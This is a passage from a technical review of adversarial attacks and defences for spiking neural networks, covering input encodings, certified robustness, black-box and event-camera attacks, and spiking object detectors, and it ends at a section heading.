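In Özdenizci and Legenstein's TinyImageNet tests at ε = 4/255, the undefended Poisson network kept 11.9% accuracy, while a directly encoded network with the same layout and number of time steps kept 0.05%. The Poisson network used a separate normalisation for each time step.

The attack used the full ensemble of surrogates, approximated the encoder's gradient by the gradient at the first convolutional layer, and averaged over only two encodings, which removes little of the noise. It therefore probably missed many adversarial examples. But a network with random input also makes some mistakes by chance, and each further attempt in the ensemble makes such a mistake more likely. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 11.9%.

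Adversarial training gave more protection than random encoding. Özdenizci and Legenstein converted an adversarially trained conventional network into a directly encoded spiking one, which kept 19.7% accuracy under the same type of attack. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 58.4% against 57.3%.

### Noise without spikes

Wu and colleagues attribute the inherent robustness of spiking networks to Poisson encoding, which they liken to randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input of a conventional network. Their own encoding adds Gaussian noise to the image once, clips the result to the normal brightness range and feeds the same noisy image, rather than spikes, to the network at every time step. They also tried fresh noise at each step, which gave less robustness, presumably because the network averages the noise out over time.

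These are their results for a VGG-5 on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255, without EOT averaging:

| Network and input | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no noise | 90.95% | 0.12% |
| Spiking, direct | 90.69% | 0.03% |
| Spiking, Poisson | 83.18% | 22.16% |
| Spiking, Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 80.29% | 37.28% |
| Spiking, Gaussian noise, variance 0.5 | 78.67% | 58.94% |

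Without noise, the spiking network was no more robust than the conventional one. In the table, it was robust only with noisy input, which Wu and colleagues never gave the conventional network. Their claim that spiking networks surpass conventional ones, which they extend to ImageNet, therefore rests on comparing noisy networks with a noiseless one. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was also low, at 2.7% for a spiking ResNet-19 with Poisson input and 8.5% with Gaussian noise.

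The last row of the table needs particular caution because noise with a variance of 0.5 pushes a mid-grey pixel outside the brightness range 48% of the time. Clipping then sets the pixel to black or white, and its gradient for that draw is zero. Some of this protection is real, since a clipped pixel doesn't pass on a small perturbation. But an attacker who uses one draw per step gets a zero gradient for nearly half of such pixels, which helps to explain why this network lost ten points when the attacker averaged over draws.

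None of these papers reports the most direct experiment, which would train two networks of the same design, one with ReLUs and one with spiking neurons, on the same noisy images and attack both with the same number of draws. Research on randomised smoothing does show that noise can protect conventional networks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) surveys smoothing results and lists a conventional CIFAR-10 network with a guaranteed accuracy of 25.2% at 8/255. Apart from a small statistical uncertainty, no attack within that bound can push accuracy below this figure. The Poisson network in the table above had 22.2%, and a better attack could only lower it. However, smoothing greatly reduced the conventional network's accuracy on unaltered images, to 52.3%.

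### From noise to a guarantee

Randomised smoothing replaces a network f with a vote. The smoothed classifier adds many samples of Gaussian noise to an image and returns the class that f chooses most often. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved for this vote. If the winning class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation can change the result as long as its Euclidean length stays below

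R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee works because a small shift of the image hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so it can hardly change the vote. It makes no assumption about how the attacker searches, so gradient masking can't inflate it. In practice, the defender estimates the probabilities by sampling, as *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (2021) explains, and R is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

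With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. A perturbation that changes each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 colour values by ε has a length of ε·√3072, or about 55ε. The radius therefore covers a change of about 1.5/255 per value, while covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. This explains why smoothing works much better for small bounds. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* lists 62.6% as the best guaranteed accuracy at 2/255.

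In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to Poisson input, which they call rate encoding. The encoder's random spikes replace the Gaussian noise, and the guarantee covers attacks that keep the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, known as the L1 norm, within a limit. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) had earlier adapted certified training for conventional networks to spiking ones in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*.

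The reason for this different measure is that Poisson noise depends on brightness. A mid-grey pixel is very noisy, but a black pixel never fires, so a single spike from it would reveal that someone had brightened it. A simple argument gives a guarantee that holds for all pixels. Changing a pixel's brightness by δᵢ changes its spike at any one step with a probability of at most |δᵢ|, if one uses the same random numbers for both images. Over T steps and all pixels, the probability that the two spike patterns differ at all is at most T·Σ|δᵢ|. No class can gain or lose more probability than that, so the vote can't change if

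Σ|δᵢ| < (p₁ − p₂) / 2T

With four time steps and the probabilities used above, the guarantee covers changes that add up to at most 0.1 across all colour values. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96, so this simple bound gives almost no guarantee against the usual attacks. A sharper analysis can enlarge the guaranteed region, especially for images with few very dark or very bright pixels. The bound also shrinks as the number of time steps grows, which is consistent with the Purdue group's finding that networks running for fewer steps kept more accuracy under attack.

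The guarantee applies only to the vote over many encodings, not to a network that classifies an image in one run. The repeated runs also use more energy. In the CIFAR-10 figures that Xu and colleagues cite, a spiking network used about a tenth of the energy of a conventional one, so about ten runs per image would cancel the saving.

Mukhoty and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

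### Spikes with a sign

Poisson encoding's noise lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and two later encodings were designed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, shift the pixel values so that they average zero and let the encoder send both negative and positive spikes. A value of −0.3, for example, produces a spike of −1 with probability 0.3. The input is less random because pixels near the average rarely fire. With Poisson encoding, they would fire about half the time if the average were mid-grey.

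The sparse encoding attack by Mukhoty and colleagues changes a limited number of spikes after encoding, much as Bagheri and colleagues did in 2018. It estimates how much each possible change would increase the loss by multiplying the gradient at that position by the size of the change, then makes the changes with the largest estimates. Mukhoty and colleagues prove the attack optimal in the sense that, if the loss were linear, no other choice of the same number of changes could increase it more. They compare the attack with attacks on the pixels and use it for adversarial training.

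The attack avoids the randomness because it changes spikes that the encoder has already drawn. It therefore assumes an attacker who can tamper with the encoder's output, which is a different threat from an altered image that the network will encode afresh. The attack still estimates the increase in loss from a gradient through the spiking layers, so a poor surrogate can mislead it too. Since signed encoding removes some of the noise, its robustness to changed pixels needs testing with the same averaging over encodings as ordinary Poisson input.

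### Adjustable randomness

Liu and colleagues proposed stochastic quantization encoding, which makes the amount of noise adjustable. It divides the brightness range into N equal intervals and, at every time step, randomly rounds each pixel to one of the two nearest levels, with probabilities that keep the average equal to the original value. With N = 2, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. The variance is 0.06, compared with 0.21 under Poisson encoding, and for any pixel it is at most 1/(4N²). Setting N to 1 gives Poisson encoding, and setting it to 255 reproduces direct encoding for ordinary images.

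They combined the encoding with existing training methods and attacked it in the same way as their directly encoded baselines. These are the accuracies of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with N = 2 and ε = 8/255:

| Training | Direct, unaltered | Direct, 50-step PGD | Quantized, unaltered | Quantized, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.85% | 0.00% | 87.36% | 6.36% |
| Adversarial | 89.81% | 14.06% | 88.51% | 20.80% |
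| RAT | 90.44% | 13.15% | 87.42% | 24.05% |
| Sparse-gradient penalty | 89.28% | 8.08% | 86.10% | 21.98% |
| TGO | 90.25% | 0.01% | 85.69% | 9.84% |

With ordinary training, full Poisson encoding gave 14.66% accuracy under the same attack, slightly more than direct encoding with adversarial training, but its accuracy on unaltered images was eight points lower.

The tests show the same warning sign as Bu's. On the adversarially trained network with direct encoding, ten steps of APGD left 14.6% accuracy and a single step from a random start left 18.1%, so the longer attack was stronger, as expected. With stochastic quantization, the single step was stronger, leaving 25.2% accuracy compared with 34.4% for APGD. The same reversal occurred with all five training methods on both CIFAR-10 architectures. Liu and colleagues also report an average over all their attacks, which makes the random encodings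 look more robust than they are because it includes these weak APGD results.

They do not describe averaging gradients over several encodings. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, such averaging lowered accuracy by five to ten points, while the gain from stochastic quantization on the adversarially trained network is less than seven. The two studies used different noise and attacks, so this doesn't show that the gain would disappear, but the gain is small enough that it needs to be tested against averaged gradients.

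Liu and colleagues also varied N in the network with ordinary training. Raising N from 2 to 8 recovered about five points of accuracy on unaltered images, but accuracy under every attack fell to nearly zero. The networks had the same design, neurons and number of time steps, so the measured robustness depended on the amount of noise.

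## Attacks made without the target's gradient

Black-box attacks don't compute the target's gradient, so a poor surrogate for that gradient can't weaken them. If a spiking network withstands these attacks better than a similar conventional network, that is potentially the best evidence that spikes protect a network. The claim that they do has also lasted longest in black-box tests. The Purdue group's largest advantage for spiking networks in 2020 came from a black-box test, and Özdenizci and Legenstein found an advantage under black-box attacks but not under white-box ones.

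The evidence comes from transfer attacks, which use examples made on another network, and from query attacks, which rely on the target's answers alone.

### Adversarial examples passed between twelve networks

Xu and colleagues measured transfer among twelve CIFAR-10 networks. Six were spiking networks. Two of these, a VGG-16 and a SEW-ResNet, were trained directly. The other four were a converted VGG-16 and a converted ResNet, each run for five and for ten time steps. The six non-spiking networks were three convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

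For each pair, they chose 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, attacked the first network at ε = 0.031 and recorded how often the second misclassified the altered images. They used FGSM, PGD, APGD and PGD with momentum, and kept the highest of the four rates. The lowest rate between two different networks was 3.7%, from a converted spiking ResNet to the large transformer ViT-L-16. The highest was 99.1%, from a conventional ResNet to its converted spiking version.

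Xu and colleagues conclude that spiking networks seldom misclassify adversarial examples from other kinds of network. Their results for a conventional VGG-16 provide a useful control:

| Source of the examples | Conventional VGG-16 | Spiking VGG-16, directly trained | SEW-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer ViT-B-32 | 13.0% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Transformer ViT-B-16 | 10.6% | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Transformer ViT-L-16 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
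| BiT, a large convolutional network | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| Conventional ResNet-20 | 82.2% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Spiking VGG-16, directly trained | 44.0% | 89.9% (white-box) | 15.3% |
| SEW-ResNet | 19.6% | 19.3% | 92.0% (white-box) |

Examples from the transformers fooled the spiking VGG-16 as rarely as the conventional one. The spiking version had a clear advantage only against examples from ResNet-20, which uses ReLUs like the conventional VGG-16. The Purdue group's black-box test had the same arrangement. Even then, two thirds of the examples fooled the spiking network. The conclusion that directly trained spiking networks are hard to fool with examples from convolutional ones therefore fits SEW-ResNet much better than VGG-16.

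SEW-ResNet resisted adversarial examples made on all the other networks, including the spiking ones. Examples from the spiking VGG-16 fooled it no more often than those from ResNet-20, so something specific to its design or training must explain the resistance.

### Why low transfer doesn't mean few failures

A transfer rate measures how often a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Two networks can both fail on nearly every image and still have a low transfer rate if they fail under different perturbations. For example, white-box attacks fooled SEW-ResNet on 92.0% of images and ViT-L-16 on 99.0%. But adversarial examples made for SEW-ResNet fooled ViT-L-16 4.8% of the time, and those made for ViT-L-16 fooled SEW-ResNet 8.1% of the time.

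An attack on one network also isn't designed to fool a second. Xu and colleagues' mixed attack combines the gradients of several networks to find perturbations that fool them all. It fooled both SEW-ResNet and ViT-L-16 with the same altered image in 93.8% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the best attack on one of them. Across the twelve CIFAR-10 pairs of a spiking and a non-spiking network, it succeeded on 73.2% to 99.5% of images. Its lowest success rate in the whole test was 61.6%, against two spiking networks, SEW-ResNet and a converted VGG-16. On ImageNet, with twice the perturbation bound, it fooled every pair at least 97.3% of the time.

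The mixed attack shows that most images have adversarial examples that fool more than one model, and that transfer rates were low because of how the ordinary attacks searched for adversarial examples. It is not a black-box attack, however.

The surrogate problem returns when the source network is spiking, because the attacker needs a surrogate gradient to make the examples. In the transfer study, white-box attacks on the four converted networks succeeded on only 48.7% to 68.4% of images, while examples made on their conventional counterparts fooled the converted networks on 98.1% to 99.1%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. Elsewhere in the paper that reports the transfer study, a white-box attack fooled a converted VGG-16 on more than 90% of images, so the transfer study apparently used weaker settings. The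 lowest transfer rate, 3.7%, came from examples that had fooled their own source network less than half the time.

### Examples from close relatives

The choice of source can change a network's apparent robustness enormously. Özdenizci and Legenstein took conventional networks without adversarial training, converted them and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples. They then attacked each spiking network directly, with examples from a twin that they had fine-tuned from a different random seed, and with examples from the conventional source network. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 8/255 (SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers):

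| Dataset | White-box | Examples from the twin | Examples from the conventional source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74% | 6.87% | 21.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.40% | 3.15% | 48.12% |
| SVHN | 10.35% | 14.96% | 89.18% |

Testing the SVHN network only with examples from its conventional source would have given a robust accuracy of 89%. Examples from the twin, made without the target's gradient, reduced it to 15%.

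An attacker without a related network can train one on the target's outputs. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) trained conventional networks to copy both spiking and conventional targets. The copies reproduced both kinds of target equally well on ordinary images, but adversarial examples made on them fooled the spiking target less often in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and copying method. The average difference was 9.7 percentage points at an ε of 64/255, which is eight times the usual bound.

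Since all the copies were conventional networks, they may have shared more weaknesses with the conventional targets. Repeating the attacks with spiking copies would test this explanation. The three exceptions were all on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the paper suggests that the random input encoding may have caused some of them. If a test queries each image only once, it can count a random change in the network's answer as a successful attack, which would make spiking targets look easier to fool than they are.

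### How Square Attack searches

Query attacks avoid the choice of a source network. The one that researchers have used on spiking networks comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. It needs the target's score for each class but no gradient, and it tries to reduce the margin

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

Once the margin falls below zero, the network misclassifies the image. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel by either +ε or −ε. It then repeats three steps:

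1. Choose a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, a random sign.
2. Set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε accordingly, and query the network.
3. Keep the change if the margin has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.

The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, then four more times. If the first squares cover a fifth of a CIFAR image, they are 14 pixels wide, and after four halvings they are 4 pixels wide. The schedule scales with the query budget.

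### Results with up to 5,000 queries

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Özdenizci and Legenstein's converted VGG11 kept 50.2% accuracy after 5,000 queries and SNN-RAT kept 46.3%. The conventional network they had converted kept 33.0%, and it was less accurate than the spiking networks at every budget beyond 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-100, the differences were smaller, with 18.8% for the converted network, 17.5% for SNN-RAT and 15.5% for the conventional network.

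Schmolli and colleagues ran the same attack on a pruned VGG-16 with 90% of its connections removed. They call it a fairer comparison than white-box attacks, because it runs identically on spiking and conventional networks. The ranking depended on the budget:

| Queries | Conventional source | Converted spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61.1% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 46.5% |
| 5,000 | 32.7% | 36.3% |

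With a different pruning method, which removes more connections from some layers than from others, the spiking network led 42.2% to 37.0% after 5,000 queries.

These leads are among the better evidence for a real difference between the two kinds of network, because no surrogate was involved. They don't show, however, that the spiking networks have fewer adversarial examples. One can check this by comparing each network's accuracy under Square Attack with its accuracy under the strongest white-box attack in the same paper. The difference is the smallest possible share of test images for which the white-box attack found an adversarial example and Square Attack didn't:

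| CIFAR-10 network | Square Attack, 5,000 queries | Strongest white-box attack | Missed by Square Attack, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, conventional source | 33.0% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| VGG11, converted | 50.2% | 9.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG11, SNN-RAT | 46.3% | 7.7% | 38.6% |
| Pruned VGG-16, conventional source | 32.7% | 19.3% | 13.4% |
| Pruned VGG-16, converted | 36.3% | 21.1% | 15.2% |
| Pruned VGG-16, spiking, directly trained with random connections | 32.2% | 8.8% | 23.4% |
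| Pruned VGG-16, spiking, directly trained with the source's connections | 33.9% | 7.1% | 26.8% |

For at least 41% of the test images, the converted VGG11 had adversarial examples within the bound that were missed after 5,000 queries, compared with 16% for its conventional source. The converted network's large lead under Square Attack therefore comes from adversarial examples that are harder to find. This still gives some protection against an attacker who has only a few thousand queries. But an attacker with access to the conventional source would do better by transferring examples from it, which reduced the converted network's accuracy to 29.8%.

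The converted and pruned VGG-16 is a more favourable case for spiking networks. It beat its source by a few points under both kinds of attack, though under white-box attacks it did so only at the largest perturbation bound, 8/255. At 2/255, the source kept 79.5% accuracy and the spiking network 62.6%. The spiking network also had 80 more epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Giving the source the same extra fine-tuning would show whether the spikes contribute anything to the lead at 8/255. The two directly trained spiking networks, which did not inherit trained weights from a conventional network, did about as well as the conventional network under Square Attack and much worse under white-box attacks.

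### Why a random search may be slower on spikes

Gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, but the attack relies on small improvements showing up in the scores, and a spiking network's scores change in steps. For example, the neuron from the first section has a potential of 0.6 and a threshold of 1. If two separate squares would each raise its potential by 0.2, together they would make it fire, but either one alone would leave the output unchanged, so the attack would undo it. In a ReLU network, the first square would shift the scores slightly, and the attack could keep it and build on it.

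The same flat stretches that leave a spike without a useful derivative can thus also slow a search that uses no derivatives. It is unclear how much this matters in a full network. The converted VGG11 sends about 148,000 spikes per image, so most squares probably change at least a few of them. Counting the queries that leave the margin exactly the same would measure the effect directly.

Larger query budgets would also help show whether the spiking network lacks adversarial examples or the attack is slower to find them. Between 500 and 5,000 queries, the pruned spiking network lost 16 points of accuracy and the conventional network it was derived from lost 28. If the attack is only slower on the spiking network, that network's accuracy should keep falling after the conventional network's has levelled off. Neither paper reports results beyond 5,000 queries, and Andriushchenko and colleagues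 designed their standard schedule for 10,000.

Neither paper includes a decision-based attack, which would be another good test. Such an attack uses only the predicted class. It typically starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. It gets the same kind of yes-or-no signal from conventional and spiking networks, so stepped scores would no longer put the search on the spiking network at a disadvantage.

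Square Attack needs a further adjustment for networks with Poisson input. It keeps a change only if the margin falls below the lowest value so far, and with random encoding that value may come from one lucky draw. The attack then discards later improvements that don't beat it. Averaging the scores over several encodings would reduce this problem but require several queries for every square.

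## Event cameras, speech and object detection

Most of the networks discussed so far classify still photographs, but engineers design spiking chips mainly for other inputs, especially event-camera output. An attacker has to alter such data differently from photographs, and some of the attacks check their gradients against the network's actual response.

### What an event camera records

Each pixel of an event camera reports changes in brightness independently of the others. An event consists of a time, two coordinates and a polarity, which is "on" if the pixel got brighter and "off" if it got darker (Büchel, Lenz and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial attacks on spiking convolutional neural networks for event-based vision*). A scene in which nothing changes produces no events.

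Researchers usually sort the events into time bins before feeding them to a network. This produces a grid with one entry for every combination of bin, pixel and polarity, so ten bins from a camera of 128 by 128 pixels give 327,680 entries. An integer grid stores the number of events in each entry, while a binary grid stores only whether there were any. Most neuromorphic chips accept only binary input, according to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*.

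The usual perturbation bound makes no sense for a binary grid, because an entry can't change by 8/255. An attacker can add an event, delete one or move one to another time, so the natural measure is the number of entries that change. A success rate means little without this number, because an attack that can change any number of entries should always succeed.

### From gradients to events

Liang and colleagues built one of the first gradient attacks for event data. A gradient assigns a fraction to every entry, and the attack has to turn these fractions into whole events. In each of up to 25 rounds, it proceeds as follows:

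1. Compute the gradient through all layers and time steps, and scale its absolute values to between 0 and 1.
2. Select entries at random, using the scaled values as probabilities. An entry with half the largest gradient has about a 50% chance.
3. Keep only the sign of the gradient at the selected entries, so that each one calls for adding or deleting an event.
4. Drop the impossible changes, such as deleting an event where there is none, and apply the rest.

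The random selection discards more than 96% of the non-zero entries, which limits the number of changes. When the gradient is zero everywhere, the attack restarts with random flips. Liang and colleagues recommend flipping each entry with a probability of 5%.

They often needed this restart because the gradient was zero everywhere at the first step for 130 of 500 recordings from N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits filmed with an event camera, and for 41 of 500 from CIFAR10-DVS. Each restart also changes much of the input, flipping about 1,700 of the 34,680 entries in their N-MNIST grid.

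The attack succeeded on 97.4% of correctly classified N-MNIST recordings and on all of those from CIFAR10-DVS. Liang and colleagues reported the average change per entry instead of the number of events changed. Büchel and colleagues later reran the attack on their own networks, where it changed a median of 865 events on N-MNIST and 1,346 on DVS-Gesture, a set of recordings of eleven kinds of hand and arm movement. It succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on both datasets.

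The original experiments include a clear case of false robustness. Targeted attacks succeeded on 99.4% of N-MNIST recordings when the network was trained with a squared-error loss, but on only 16.8% when it was trained with cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers. Liang and colleagues noticed that during the attack the second-to-last layer of the cross-entropy network fired more and more, until the output stopped responding even to random flips. They raised that layer's firing threshold while generating adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the unmodified network. With this change, untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time on all their datasets. Targeted attacks on event data also improved at first, but got worse when the threshold was too high.

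### Fewer events

*DVS-Attacks*, a 2021 paper by Marchisio and colleagues, uses cruder attacks. Some try changes by brute force, and another adds events at fixed positions. Büchel and colleagues reran the paper's gradient-based attack and found that it made a median of more than 227,000 changes per gesture recording, which they attributed to its lack of bounds and rounding.

Büchel and colleagues' own attack, SpikeFool, changes far fewer events. It treats the boundary between two classes as if it were straight, calculates the shortest step to it, concentrates that step in a few entries and rounds the result to whole events. It repeats this until the network misclassifies the recording. Close to the boundary, the attack gets stuck because the calculated steps become too small to make any neuron cross its threshold. It succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings before they set a minimum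 step size. Their main test used that minimum, and the attack succeeded on 99.5% of recordings, changing a median of 256 events.

The sparse dynamic attack (SDA) from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* relies less on the gradient. It tries to reduce the margin by which the correct class leads. It first computes a gradient, using the potential-dependent surrogate from the same paper, and shortlists the entries where a flip should reduce the margin most. The list has ten entries in the first round and ten more in each later round. The attack then flips each entry separately and runs the network to measure the change in the margin. It discards flips that increase the margin and applies the others together. Once the network misclassifies the recording, the attack sorts the flips by their measured effect and removes as many of the weakest as it can while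 preserving the misclassification.

SDA measures the effect of a whole event, which avoids the error of estimating it from a gradient. It also keeps flips that leave the margin unchanged, so it can combine two events that only together make a neuron fire, whereas Square Attack would undo the first flip.

The paper compares SDA with three earlier attacks on binary grids with ten time bins. One of them, GSAttack, changes the raw events before binning and uses a smooth random approximation to choose among discrete changes. Each attack faced 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset. The table gives the success rate and the median number of changed entries in successful attacks:

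| Attack | N-MNIST | DVS-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91%, 1,162 | 100%, 7,587 | 100%, 2,191 |
| SpikeFool | 97%, 356 | 69%, 1,908 | 100%, 491 |
| GSAttack | 91%, 2,905 | 71%, 8,522 | 65%, 8,741 |
| SDA | 100%, 171 | 100%, 770 | 100%, 303 |

For CIFAR10-DVS, 303 entries are less than 0.1% of the grid. SDA fooled the same networks every time, so the failures of SpikeFool and GSAttack don't indicate robustness. The number of changes an attack needs depends on the network and on how researchers bin the events. SpikeFool needed 1,908 changes on the gestures here, but about 200 in Büchel and colleagues' tests, which used 200-millisecond slices and a different network.

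The surrogate still matters when an attack measures effects, because it determines which entries the attack tries. When SDA could change fewer than 800 entries on CIFAR10-DVS, it succeeded on 34% to 82% of recordings, depending on the surrogate. SpikeFool's success rate varied more, from 8% to 70%, and was lowest with the potential-dependent surrogate that worked best for SDA.

### Longer runs and stronger leaks

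Two further experiments with SDA on CIFAR10-DVS could be read as evidence that temporal processing protects a network. In the first, the number of time steps varied:

| Time steps | Accuracy on unaltered recordings | SDA success | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.5% | 100% | 87 |
| 10 | 78.2% | 100% | 303 |
| 20 | 82.4% | 89% | 2,570 |

Some increase is expected, because one entry covers a fifth of the recording with five bins but only a twentieth with twenty, so each flip matters less. That could explain a fourfold rise, but the median rose about thirtyfold. The longer run may make the network more robust, or the gradient may become less reliable for shortlisting useful entries as it passes back through more steps. The attack failed on 11% of recordings even though its only limit was a cap of 500 rounds, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

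In the second experiment, a stronger leak made the network harder to fool. The median number of changes rose from 106 without a leak to 153, 303 and 402 at leak factors of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. SpikeFool's medians also rose as the leak got stronger. A protective effect is more plausible for event data than for still images, because an added event is a brief disturbance whose effect on a leaky neuron fades. But a strong leak also shrinks the gradient for early events, and both attacks depend on that gradient. The attacks fooled every network on every recording, so any protection is limited to the larger number of events an attacker has to change.

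Yu and colleagues' retiming attack shows that spiking networks have little protection against changes in timing alone. On DVS-Gesture, it succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the events. Networks with integer grids resisted the attack better than those with binary grids. A monitor that checks the number of events would not detect the attack, because retiming leaves that number unchanged.

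### Why frame attacks look weak on CIFAR10-DVS

Researchers have also attacked event data as they would ordinary images, by slightly changing every value in an integer grid. On an undefended network for CIFAR10-DVS, the best such attack in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* succeeded on 45.9% of recordings at ε = 8/255 and on 10.2% at 2/255. On a network with plain adversarial training, Wang and colleagues reached a 49.1% success rate with their adaptive surrogate. If that rate covers all test recordings, the network kept 50.9% accuracy, compared with 11.6% for their CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training.

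Part of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks, since those using the standard surrogate had succeeded only 36.1% of the time on Wang and colleagues' network. Adversarial training can't be the main reason for the low success rates, because the undefended network was about as hard to attack. Vulnerability also varies between networks, as Hao and colleagues had reached a 74.1% success rate on another undefended one.

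The data format probably matters most. In an integer grid, 1 stands for one event, so unless the counts are rescaled, a bound of 8/255 allows a change of about a thirtieth of an event. If a first-layer neuron sees a window of 3 by 3 pixels with two polarities, and all its weights equal w, the frame attack can shift its input at any one time step by at most 18 × 8/255 × w, or 0.56w, while adding a single event shifts it by w. Over the whole grid, the frame attack may make changes equivalent to about 10,000 events, but it has to spread them so thinly that many neurons never cross their thresholds.

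Attacks that add, delete or move whole events fool networks on the same dataset almost every time. The low success of frame attacks therefore shows mainly that these networks tolerate fractions of events, which no event camera can produce. Measuring what adversarial training achieves on event data would require attacking the trained networks with SDA or retiming and counting the changes.

Büchel and colleagues trained networks to recognize gestures with a version of TRADES, attacked them with SpikeFool and counted the changed events. With a moderate weight on robustness, the median number of changed events rose from 438 to 1,434, while accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3%. The attack still succeeded on 97.7% of recordings, so the success rate alone would not have shown the benefit.

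### From simulation to a chip

All the attacks so far ran on simulated networks. A neuromorphic chip computes slightly differently, which might stop an adversarial example from working if it depends on a few well-placed events. Büchel and colleagues tested this on Speck2b, a SynSense prototype chip with 327,000 neurons, and describe their work as the first demonstration of adversarial examples on neuromorphic hardware.

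The chip has no time steps, and each neuron updates when an event arrives. The weights have only eight bits, and the chip can drop events when too many arrive at once. Büchel and colleagues made the adversarial examples in simulation, using two-millisecond bins, then sent the chip the original events plus the ones the attack added. They left out the attack's deletions, which were rare.

The network misclassified 93.3% of 777 attacked gesture recordings in simulation and 88.1% on the chip, so the hardware made the attack only slightly less effective. The successful attacks on the chip increased the number of events by a median of 903, or 9.3%.

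This attack requires editing the events between the camera and the network. A flickering light or screen in the camera's view would be easier to arrange. As a step towards this, Büchel and colleagues computed patches of events to make the network output a chosen gesture whatever the person is doing. They inserted the patches digitally at random positions within the area of the gesture. Averaged over the eleven target classes, the patches produced the chosen gesture 77% of the time in simulation and 68% on the chip, compared with about 20% for random patches.

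The results behind the averages vary widely. The patch for "arm roll" worked 64% of the time in simulation but only 5% on the chip, which couldn't process the burst of events at the start of the patch. When the target was waving with the right hand, even random events produced that answer 77% of the time on the chip. Büchel and colleagues name showing a real patch to a real camera as future work.

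### Spiking object detectors

An object detector must draw a box around every object in a picture and name it. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking detectors on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset. They used ten steps of PGD to lower the total confidence of all detections, and measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for correctly placed and labelled boxes.

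Spiking did not protect the detectors from attack. SpikeYOLO's mAP fell by 91% at ε = 8/255, and the other two advanced designs lost at least 95% of theirs at 4/255. YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional detector, lost 96% at 8/255. In every case most of the detections disappeared, so an operator could notice that something was wrong.

The fourth spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, behaved differently. Its mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but 71% of its detections remained, nearly all of them wrong. A monitor that counts detections would have missed most of the damage. Kang and Baek call this "quality corruption" and suggest it may be related to the design's suitability for neuromorphic chips. They note that EMS-YOLO is the only one of the four that uses purely binary spikes and avoids operations such chips can't perform, but acknowledge that they can't establish the cause from one detector.

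A weak attack is another possible explanation:

| Attack on EMS-YOLO | ε | Detections removed | Loss of mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| 10-step PGD | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| 10-step PGD | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| 100-step APGD | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The attack is designed to remove detections, and any perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255. It could therefore have removed at least 75% of detections at the larger bound, but it removed only 29%. The 100-step attack removed 89%. So the detections that survived ten steps probably did so because the ten-step attack was bad at removing them, although its large perturbation still ruined the bounding boxes.

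Kang and Baek reject gradient masking as the explanation because examples transferred from other detectors had little effect, and an attack aimed at the membrane potentials added to the damage only on EMS-YOLO. These results show that the gradient carries useful information, but it may still be too inaccurate for ten large steps. Under either explanation, a standard attack that needs little compute can leave a detector producing a plausible number of false boxes. Kang and Baek also found no good remedy. The best of ten filters restored the mAP to only 0.249, and adversarial training destroyed the detector's normal accuracy.

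### Every small change to a spoken word

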